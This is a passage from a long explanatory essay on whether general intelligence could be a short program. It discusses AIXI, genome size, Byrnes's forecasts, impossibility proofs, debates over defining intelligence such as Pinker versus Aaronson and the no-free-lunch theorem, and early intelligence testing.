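Suppose only two programs remain after step 2. In the 10-bit program, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right lever gives nothing. In the 13-bit program, the right lever gives 5 and the left gives nothing. The first program is 3 bits shorter, so it has 2³ = 8 times the weight. For the next move, the left lever therefore scores 8 × 1 = 8 and the right lever scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI pulls left. If it gets no reward, it eliminates the first program and pulls right from then on.

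Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. This follows from his definition of "more intelligent", which compares agents by the reward they can expect under these same weights. He and Legg later developed that definition into a measure of intelligence. But AIXI does not do well everywhere. Hutter's own example is a world in which the first action leads permanently to either heaven or hell and nothing indicates which action leads where, so no agent can be sure of choosing correctly. The choice of programming language also matters more than it first seemed. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a perverse choice can make AIXI behave very badly.

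No computer can run AIXI. Step 2 requires the output of every program, and some programs run forever without producing the next bit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell those programs from ones that are just slow, which is also why nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A computer could approximate AIXI's choice better and better, but nobody could tell when it had reached the right answer.

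Hutter therefore designed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs of up to l bits that respond within t steps per turn. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXItl uses a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overestimates this reward, and each turn it takes the action with the highest estimate. There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so a turn takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. The search for proofs happens once, at the start, and usually takes far longer.

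With l = 1,000, enough for about 125 characters of code, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For a program as long as Carmack expects, say 30,000 lines of 40 characters or about 10 million bits, 2^l has nearly three million digits.

AIXI shows that general intelligence is easy to specify, because the whole recipe fits in a few pages. This is a good answer to the view that general ability must, even in principle, be a huge collection of special tricks. But Carmack's claim requires a program that is both short and fast, and AIXI is no evidence that one exists. Hutter saw this problem and expected practical systems to need special-purpose methods from the start. He also worried that evolution's enormous computation might have put information into human genes that nobody could derive efficiently from a simple definition of intelligence.

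### What the genome can hold

The size of the genome limits how much information of that kind there can be. Human DNA has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3.2 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.4 × 10⁹ bits = 8 × 10⁸ bytes, or 800 megabytes.

The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording even one bit about each would take more than 15,000 times the genome's capacity, so the genome can't be a wiring diagram. It must contain something more like rules for growing a brain and changing it with experience. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet a single human brain design, without further modification, let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

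But 800 megabytes could hold 20 million lines of code at 40 characters a line, more than 600 times what Carmack expects. Much of the genome is repetitive, and much of the rest builds livers and bones. The part that matters for learning is therefore surely smaller, but nobody knows by how much. The genome's size is consistent with a program of 30,000 lines or one as long as an operating system.

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* suspects that pieces of the brain's algorithm aren't in the genes, because other machinery in the growing body builds them. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and the genome runs on a living cell. A computer that started from the genome would also need a simulation of the cell's chemistry, which could be much longer than the genome. Engineers may need only the learning rule, but they can skip the chemistry only if the two can be separated.

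The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, offers some evidence for such a rule. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation, and that its areas differ mainly in what they are connected to. Byrnes describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and is built from 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers.

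The most striking evidence is a ferret experiment that Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported in 2000. They rerouted nerve fibers from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway on one side of the brain. They then trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light that reached only the normal side. When a light reached only the rerouted side, the ferrets also went to the spout for lights. Cortex that would normally have processed sound had learned to process visual input, though the resulting vision was not very sharp.

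This is good evidence that cortex is flexible but weaker evidence that the rule is simple, because a part copied a hundred million times can still be complicated. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories of the six layers disagree and no simulation based on them does anything useful.

AI may already have much of what the cortex has. Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning research has already uncovered much of how the cortex works. If he is right, the cortex's uniformity supports the hardware claim instead, because machines already have something like its rule and may mainly need more of everything else. A third reader thinks the main thing language models lack is an equivalent of the older regions beneath the cortex, and expects AGI to be a language model with some additions.

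### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes gives the fullest recent statement of the algorithm claim. He expects that language models will never do what groups of people can do, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without outside help. He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He also thinks somebody will eventually find a learning method that has this core, probably in 5 to 25 years. Such a system could learn a new trade as a person does, without anyone first assembling training data for it.

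He guesses that the new method could train a human-level system from scratch on one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He expects that once the method did anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further research would take it past human ability in essentially every field.

If the comparison is with a model like Chinchilla, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a thousandth is 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That would take a chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ten weeks. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain implies at least 10²² FLOP over a human lifetime, more than ten times as much. So either the brain does less useful calculation than Carlsmith found plausible, or the new method would have to learn more efficiently than people do. Either is possible, but Byrnes's figure is a guess based on his opinions about what the brain computes.

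If he's right, governments would gain only a little from watching large data centers. Tens of thousands of people and groups could train such a system once they knew the method, and the research leading to it would look like academics experimenting with toy models.

The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that people could have invented wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin years earlier. Mathematicians have also long failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof might still turn out to be elegant.

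That reply makes it more plausible that a simple method is still undiscovered, but less plausible that anyone will find it soon. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* says that a simple core could still take a long time to turn into working algorithms. Another reader argues that if language models stall, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better method within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found one. The best answer in the discussion is that researchers can afford to try many ideas. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps a human lifetime's worth of computation, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The reader who gives these figures still wouldn't put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 percent on such grounds alone.

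### Attempts to prove it impossible

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a theorem that looks fatal to the idea of a short program for intelligence. Any computable predictor that can learn a wide enough range of sequences must itself be complex. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any predictor p. Build a sequence by running p on the bits so far and writing down the opposite of its prediction. Then p gets every bit wrong.
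2. The program that generates this sequence is p with a few lines added, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p.
3. Suppose p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It can't learn this one, so this one's complexity must be greater than n.
4. Therefore p must have a complexity of at least about n.

Legg also showed that beyond a certain point, which he put on the order of 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a given predictor is this powerful, even if it is. He concluded that researchers would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

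But a program that is complex in Legg's sense can still be short by a programmer's standards. Legg also proved that a predictor slightly longer than n bits is enough to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Carmack's 10 million bits would be enough for a predictor that learns any sequence a program of nearly that length could generate.

Legg himself supplied a second way around the theorem. The sequences that defeat every simple predictor take extremely long to compute. One short, fixed predictor will eventually learn every sequence whose nth bit a program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, and most things people want to predict are presumably no harder than that. But this predictor works by running every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which comes to about 2²⁰², or 6 × 10⁶⁰, steps by the hundredth bit. The algorithm claim therefore faces the same problem as it did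 with AIXItl, that the program is short and general but hopelessly slow.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) disputed the claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argued that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. They imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She only has to find a program of limited size that acts like a person slightly more often than chance. The proof shows that a fast method for this task could also distinguish data that some small program fits perfectly from data on which no small program does noticeably better than chance. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method can do that for all data.

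The proof's key assumption is that the engineer's method must work for every distribution of situations and behavior. Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that human behavior is one particular distribution, and it may have structure that makes it much easier to learn than the worst case. Learning arbitrary labels for pictures is intractable too, but machines learn to recognize cats because the labels aren't arbitrary. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define mathematically what makes behavior human-like and account for the built-in biases that help particular learning methods with particular data. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that human-like cognition is easy to learn.

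Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* has a similar gap. It argues that AGI is impossible because the brain is a complex system and no mathematical model can predict such a system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown this at most for the kinds of mathematics now in use. He also distinguishes emulating a brain, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. AGI needs only simulation, and it needs to perform only somewhere within the human range, which doesn't require perfect prediction. Carmack and Byrnes can therefore accept everything Landgrebe and Smith say about emulation and still expect a short program.

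### Old forecasts and problems without structure

The historical record is a more serious difficulty. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* quotes a 1958 speech in which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, announced that there were now machines that could think, learn and create. They thought they had found the main method, which was to search through possible steps toward a goal, guided by rules of thumb. In 1965, Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

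The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy, an idea he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People see an early success and assume it lies on a continuous path to the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress toward landing on the moon.

Byrnes could agree with all of this, since he thinks researchers who expect language models to grow into superintelligence are making the same mistake. Simon's failure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if Moravec was right about the brain, even the correct algorithm would have failed on the computers of the time. But the record is a reason to be less confident about how many pieces are missing, since researchers who haven't yet found one missing method can't easily tell whether they will need another after it.

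In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat argues that several algorithms are missing. Following Simon, he calls a problem well-structured if it has a definite test for a solution, a known set of possible states and a known set of moves. Chess is the standard example. Roitblat says AI has succeeded only on problems of this kind, or on messier ones that people first simplified into this kind. People choose the network's design, the training data, the task and the measure of success, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

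Roitblat's best example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard. A computer could try every arrangement. A person may notice that every domino covers one red and one black square, while the two missing corners have the same color, so dominoes can't cover this board or a larger one cut the same way. Roitblat wrote in 2025 that current models could repeat such insights from the web but could not have one about a problem with no published answer.

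That claim has not held up well. In January 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and software checked it step by step. Mathematicians found similar results, proved by similar methods, in the literature, so the insight was modest, but the two systems had no published solution to copy.

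A proof checker still provides a definite test of success, so Roitblat can argue that nobody has shown a machine handling a truly open problem, such as deciding whether to raise Venice or build flood barriers. His inference from training is weaker, because a simple rule for adjusting parameters can produce a system that solves problems in complicated ways. Natural selection only keeps some genes and discards others, yet it produced people who can see the trick with the dominoes.

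Roitblat's view is closer to Carmack's than his criticism of current AI suggests. He thinks AGI is possible but requires discoveries that nobody can schedule. Once they have all been made, he writes, "it may then be only a small step to general intelligence".

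## The objection that intelligence is not well defined

Carmack, Byrnes and Roitblat disagree about how many discoveries are still needed, but all three write about general intelligence as a definite thing that a machine could have. Critics dispute this. Some point out that experts have never agreed on a definition. Others argue that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that no mind, including a human's, is general, or that "human level" isn't a fixed standard. Critics often make these objections together, but some are much stronger than others.

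### Seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions, half of them from psychologists and the rest from dictionaries, expert groups and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first widely used intelligence test, thought the core of intelligence was judgment, or good sense. Lewis Terman thought it was the ability to think abstractly. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Among AI researchers, Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems, and Roger Schank thought it meant getting better over time.

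Some of these definitions differ only in wording, but others lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. A chess program that plays superbly but never learns is intelligent by Minsky's definition, and a newborn baby is not. Schank's definition implies the opposite in both cases.

Legg and Hutter thought it too pessimistic to conclude that nobody can define intelligence. They found that three features kept recurring in existing definitions. Intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it involves succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They didn't mention learning because they thought an agent would need it to succeed so widely.

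They also conceded that no definition is objectively correct, and theirs settles some disagreements without addressing them. The psychologist Cyril Burt, for example, wanted to exclude a child's zeal and industry from any measure of intelligence. But hard work helps people achieve their goals, so a measure of how well they achieve them will include it.

Aguilera Briones doubts that better machines will bring the two sides closer together, and draws on what the philosopher W. B. Gallie in 1956 called essentially contested concepts, such as democracy and art. People who understand these words still disagree about where they apply, because they use them partly to describe and partly to praise. Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. Similarly, when Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI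 in the language model GPT-4, most critics accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

Gallie's idea only partly fits this case. Among other things, he requires the rivals to look back to a shared original example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do so here. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but some critics deny that it is general. People can also end a dispute about a word by agreeing on a convention. Astronomers argued about whether Pluto was a planet until they voted on a definition in 2006, which official usage has followed since, but nobody has held a similar vote on AGI.

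### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly rejected the common picture of intelligence as a single scale with a mouse near the bottom, Einstein near the top and machines climbing past them both. He doubted that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a cat by intelligence.

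*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answers this objection with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw and hit, which are different skills. But every major league center fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, and so is clearly better at playing center field.

"Smarter" has a clear meaning when one side is ahead on every ability, but otherwise the answer depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose a person scores 5 for memory, 6 for reasoning and 8 for movement. A machine that scores 9, 9 and 9 beats the person under any weighting. A machine that scores 9, 9 and 2 wins by 20 to 19 if the three abilities count equally, but loses by 22 to 27 if movement counts double.

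A commenter under the Princeton post objected that everybody knows which skills playing center field requires, but nobody can list the skills that make up intelligence. That is true, but people can compare performance on tasks, such as drafting a contract or diagnosing a rash, without knowing which mental abilities each task uses. No list of tasks would be complete, but if a machine did better than people on every task in a very long list, there would be little reason to dispute that it was generally intelligent.

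Kelly also predicted that no single machine will do everything better than people, because a design that does many jobs has to compromise on each. He may be right, but the prediction makes sense only if "better than people at everything" means something.

Kelly has a better point about amounts of intelligence. The center-field comparison ranks players but doesn't give a unit, so "twice as smart" still has no clear meaning. He wrote that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in machine intelligence, and that the experts he asked agreed they had no way to measure it. But without a measure, nobody could show that the growth wasn't exponential either.

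### Pinker and the sped-up Einstein

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the concept of general intelligence is meaningless because intelligence always depends on a goal. His essay appears with a reply by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball tactic is clever, for example, may depend on whether the team wants to win or lose, or on whether it plays under professional or college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring only "better and better gadgets".

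This doesn't follow, because the same abilities can serve many goals. Reading and planning are useful in almost any job. Engineers don't have to build a separate machine for each goal, since a language model can take its goal from the user's instructions. Pinker wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show off what it could do. By 2026, people were using the same language models for both tasks and for programming.

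Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. Instead, he described a machine that almost anyone would call superintelligent. It would say whatever Einstein would have said, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. The real Einstein took about eleven years to reach general relativity from there, or four days at the machine's speed. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. If the brain's work is computation, as he assumed, such machines are possible in principle, and whether anyone can build them is an engineering question.

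Pinker made three replies:

- Einstein was brilliant at physics but not at everything. In politics, he thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself.
- The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster is little help.
- Scientists also need experiments, which take as long as they take.

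The argument about searching is correct if the search is blind. If each additional bit of length doubles the number of possible theories, a thousandfold speedup lets the search cover theories only ten bits longer, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. But Aaronson answered that his machine would already have Einstein's talent for skipping most of the search, and that he had added the speed afterward. The point about experiments is stronger. Aaronson had already accepted that his machine would have to wait a very long time, by its own standards, for people to run the experiments it proposed. This wait would limit how fast the machine could advance science, but people could still recognize it as superintelligent.

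Aaronson published his second exchange with Pinker in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* the following month. In it, Pinker said he wasn't quibbling about a word. Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and anyone would recognize Superman, but no single kind of body produces all of these. Pinker thought superintelligence was the same sort of wish list, and he called it incoherent because nobody could physically build it.

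Aaronson replied that this was a different objection. He called a concept coherent if people could recognize an example of it. By that standard, a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. If Pinker accepted that people could recognize superintelligence, he needed evidence that it was impossible. Aaronson saw no reason to think the human brain was near the limit of intelligence, because the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy supply had restricted its growth, and evolution had never selected for skill at advanced mathematics.

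Pinker kept his view, telling the Harvard Gazette (2023) that AGI is incoherent in the way a "general machine" is. But a computer is fairly close to a general machine. Aaronson had earlier imagined a 19th-century skeptic who asks why anyone would expect one device to do sums, play music, send messages and order food. The skeptic would have been right that each of these would take a great deal of work, but the idea of such a device was still coherent.

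Pinker gives the example of nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which people predicted in the 1960s. Nobody makes them because they would be very hard to build and hardly worth having. This is a good reason to doubt any particular forecast of AGI, but it doesn't show that intelligence is poorly defined, since everyone knows what a nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner would be.

### Whether people have general intelligence

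In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that even human intelligence isn't general. They think evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but programs that aren't particularly hard to write play far better. In the group's view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good only compared with other humans.

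Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed this argument on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. In their view, a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. They said a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

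Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, ways to fill in a form with 50 yes-or-no boxes. An arbitrary rule for accepting or rejecting forms requires a separate decision about each one, so storing it takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is more than a brain could hold if each of its 10¹⁵ synapses stored one bit.

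But nobody wants to learn such a rule. People use rules more like "reject the form if box 12 is empty". The Carlsen example has a similar weakness. It shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but that is little evidence of the range of things they can learn. A person who becomes fairly good at chess, medicine and plumbing has shown a wide range even if machines are better at all three.

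The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "general", as the group seems to recognize. It grants that people can learn "a wide range of incredible things". It wants researchers to aim for what it calls superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. That goal is more demanding than AGI, so the group's argument shouldn't reassure people who fear AGI. The new definition is also incomplete, because the group doesn't say how to decide which tasks are useful.

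### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that true generality isn't feasible. David Wolpert proved a version for machine learning in the 1990s. He showed that if every possible rule connecting inputs to labels is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average error on inputs they haven't seen.

Suppose that there are three inputs, A, B and C, and that a rule labels each one yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules, all equally likely. The learner finds out that A is yes and B is yes, which leaves only two rules:

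- A yes, B yes, C yes
- A yes, B yes, C no

C is equally likely to be labeled yes or no, so any guess has a 50 percent chance of being right. A learner that expects C to match A and B does no better than one that expects the opposite or tosses a coin. Even after a million labels, a learner can't predict the next one better than chance, because half of the remaining rules label it yes and half no.

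In a world like that, nobody could learn anything from experience. The real world has patterns, so some rules are more likely than others. Suppose that the two rules that give all three inputs the same label each have a probability of 1/4, and that the other six have a probability of 1/12 each. After A and B turn out to be yes, the same two rules remain, but the first is now three times as likely as the second. The chance that C is also yes is

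(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

A learner that expects C to match is now right 75 percent of the time. The theorem is still true, but its assumption no longer holds. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids the assumption in a similar way, by giving more weight to shorter programs. The theorem doesn't show how much of the real world's structure a single method can exploit, which is what matters for AGI.

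Goldfeder and colleagues also make the point with a separate argument about energy. If a machine divides a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each one shrinks to nothing. This argument works only if the tasks have nothing in common, but learning to read, for example, is already part of learning law or chemistry. The group accepts that training on several tasks can help when they share a structure, but warns that tasks can also interfere with one another.

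The group's best example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A specialist may well beat a generalist with the same resources, but AGI only has to match people, who also divide their effort among many tasks.

### What counts as human level

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws a narrower lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem, that nobody can call a learner general without saying, at least roughly, which tasks it will face and how often. Majumdar makes a similar complaint about "human-level intelligence". People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks, way to combine scores or time limit. A machine multiplying two ten-digit numbers could be compared with a person working in her head or one using a calculator, and a machine playing chess could be compared with Magnus Carlsen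 or an adult who barely knows the rules.

Majumdar therefore defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a measure of performance and a budget for resources such as compute and time. Majumdar then proves that a system can be AGI for one set of probabilities and not for another. Given a task that the system does well and one that it does badly, it passes if only the first ever comes up and fails if only the second does. This is correct, but something similar is true of any skill, since even a good driver would fail a test that consisted entirely of reversing through fog.

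The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI, but the proof doesn't establish this. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks and a system fails on 2 percent. To push it over the limit, examiners would have to replace a little over 3 percent of the tasks, chosen at random, with tasks it can't do. An arbitrarily small change would be enough only if the system was already at the limit.

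Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are "not false but undefined" unless the speaker supplies all these details. Mathematicians do need those details for a proof. The word "tall" is also incomplete without a comparison group, but in ordinary speech listeners can usually tell whether the speaker means tall for a child or for a basketball player, and they can ask if they aren't sure.

### What follows from the objection

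Critics draw at least three conclusions from these arguments. The most modest is that anyone who says AGI is near, far off or already here should explain what they mean by it. This requires only that people use the term in different ways and that the differences affect the answer, and both premises are well supported. When Aguilera Briones used several families of definition to judge a single claim that AGI had arrived, the results conflicted. Optimists can accept this conclusion without changing their views.

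The claim that nobody can check forecasts of AGI also assumes that the forecasters haven't provided a test and can't. Many haven't, but Cotra tied her forecast to the growth rate of the world economy, and the writers Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus made concrete bets about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Even a vague forecast can be clearly wrong. Simon never defined "any work a man can do", but nobody thinks that machines could do it by 1985.

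Majumdar's mathematical reason for doubt is that no program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. But the same limit applies to almost any interesting fact about how programs behave, and engineers still test programs. If a system succeeds at 1,000 tasks drawn at random from an agreed collection, examiners can be about 95 percent confident that it would fail on less than 0.3 percent of the collection.

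In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on an investment firm's blog, Adams (2026) uses the objection to dismiss warnings of catastrophe. He says nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, and that fears of AI ending human life are "not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures". He would rather discuss hardness, the computer science term for the kind of intractability that van Rooij and colleagues relied on. A standard example of a hard problem is finding the shortest route through many cities.

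Adams's first premise is wrong about at least one definition of intelligence, since Hutter, Legg and others have proved theorems about theirs. Computational hardness does limit every machine, but a machine could be far more capable than people without solving any hard problem perfectly, just as delivery companies find good routes without finding the shortest. Adams also says that society should demand a theory as rigorous as that of computational hardness before it takes extreme measures against AI, but governments have taken extreme measures against pandemics without such a theory.

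The boldest conclusion drawn from this objection is that AGI is impossible or meaningless. A critic can't claim both, because showing that something is impossible requires knowing what it would be. A square circle, for example, is impossible because both words have clear meanings. The critic could define AGI as being good at every conceivable task, which finite memory makes impossible. But humans don't meet that requirement either, so this wouldn't show that a machine couldn't match them.

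Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, doubts that AGI is feasible because, he argues, intelligence makes sense only in a biological context, where it is the ability to survive. He accepts that this definition makes every living thing intelligent, including a bacterium. If he is right, a machine may require something like a body and needs of its own to be intelligent in his sense, but it might do a physicist's work without them.

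The critic can show that AGI is meaningless only by assuming that a word without an exact definition has no meaning. Health is a counterexample. It has no exact definition and it isn't one quantity, since a person can have a strong heart and bad knees. Nobody could rank everyone in a city by health. Doctors can still tell that a patient has recovered from pneumonia, and they can test a forecast that a new drug will make most patients healthier.

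Life is just as hard to define. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, though everyone agrees that horses are and rocks aren't. More research on viruses may not settle this, because biologists mostly agree about what viruses do. AGI could turn out the same way. If machines overtake people in one ability after another, as the Princeton CITP post expects, it may be unclear for several years whether AGI has arrived, even though anyone can check whether a machine can do a particular job.

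## "Intelligence is what the tests test"

Psychologists faced the objection that intelligence is poorly defined long before anyone tried to build AI. By the early 1920s, they had given intelligence tests to schoolchildren in several countries and to about 1.7 million American soldiers, but they still hadn't agreed on what intelligence was. Edwin Boring answered that intelligence is what the tests test. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom write in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) that the first thing psychology students learn about this definition is that it's silly. But Boring's article is much more careful than his one-line definition suggests.

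### The army tests and Lippmann's attack

During the First World War, the US Army used intelligence tests to find candidates for officer training and to screen out men it considered mentally unfit. The results caused alarm after the war because the recruits' average "mental age" was measured at about fourteen. The writer Lothrop Stoddard used the figure in a book predicting the downfall of civilization.

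The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) called this nonsense in *Debunking Intelligence Experts*, a six-article series for the *New Republic*. He argued that the average adult can't be less intelligent than the average adult, and that Stoddard might as well have written that the average mile is three quarters of a mile long. The standard for adults came from a few hundred Californians. When 1.7 million soldiers did worse, Lippmann argued, the sensible conclusion was that the Californians had been a poor sample.

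Lippmann also doubted that the tests measured intelligence at all. Alfred Binet had tried for years to define it and failed, so he collected puzzles and kept those that about 65 percent of children of a given age could solve. A score therefore shows how a person compares with others on those puzzles. Lippmann compared this to sorting pebbles by holding each one against a standard pebble, which puts them in order without weighing any. More men would have earned an A on the army's tests if the examiners had allowed more time. They set the time limits so that at most 5 percent of an average group would finish, and 4.5 percent of the men earned an A.

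Lippmann accepted that different tests largely agreed. Psychologists measure this agreement by correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they show no such tendency. The army's main test, Alpha, had a correlation of 0.80 with Beta, its test for men who couldn't read English. But the tests had a common origin and looked much alike, so they could all be measuring a knack for puzzles. He wrote that nobody knew whether this was "the capacity to pass tests or the capacity to deal with life". The tests' correlation with teachers' judgments of schoolwork was only 0.45. He thought that the tests could help schools sort children into classes but that this didn't make them a measure of intelligence.

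### What Boring wrote

Boring answered such doubts in 1923 in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. He added a note that the article was not a reply to Lippmann's "latest series", which had appeared after he wrote it, but he didn't say which series he meant.

Boring began with what psychologists had observed. When a large group of people take a test, their scores differ widely. When they retake it, their scores change little, and they rank in nearly the same order on a different test. Children improve until about age fourteen on average, but each child keeps roughly the same rank among children of the same age. Something fairly stable therefore affects the scores. He proposed to call it intelligence and to define it, "at the start", as the capacity to do well on the tests.

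The words "at the start" matter because Boring was proposing a convention for beginning research, not claiming to have discovered what intelligence is. He admitted that the definition was narrow and that ordinary people mean much more by "intelligence". He wished psychologists had picked a more technical term, and he expected further observation to extend the definition.

He also insisted that the tests leave out a great deal. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, but nobody questioned their value to the army. He thought "mental age" was a misleading name, because skill and knowledge probably keep growing throughout adult life. An average of fourteen meant only that one capacity stops developing at about that age. He found this no more alarming than the fact that Americans stop growing taller at about twenty.

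To extend the definition, Boring proposed to measure how strongly other abilities correlate with test scores. He made a mistake when he explained how to read the result. If an ability has a correlation of 60 percent with intelligence, he wrote, it is roughly 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent some special ability. The usual measure of such shares is variance, which describes how widely scores are spread, and the shared part of the variance is the square of the correlation:

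0.6² = 0.36.

So intelligence accounts for 36 percent of the differences between people in that ability, and other things for 64 percent. The special ability is the larger part, so these percentages are better support than Boring's own figure for his warning not to forget special abilities. By the same rule, Lippmann's correlation of 0.45 means the tests accounted for about 20 percent of the differences in schoolwork.

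### The common factor in numbers

Boring thought that different tests agree because each one draws on a special ability and on a common factor that they all share. The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this idea in 1904, and psychologists call the common factor g.

Suppose that a vocabulary test has a correlation of 0.8 with g, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a memory test 0.6. These numbers are called loadings. If g is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings:

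- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and memory: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- arithmetic and memory: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

A researcher can't observe g, but can calculate the three correlations from people's scores and work backward. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third cancels the other two loadings:

0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64 = 0.8².

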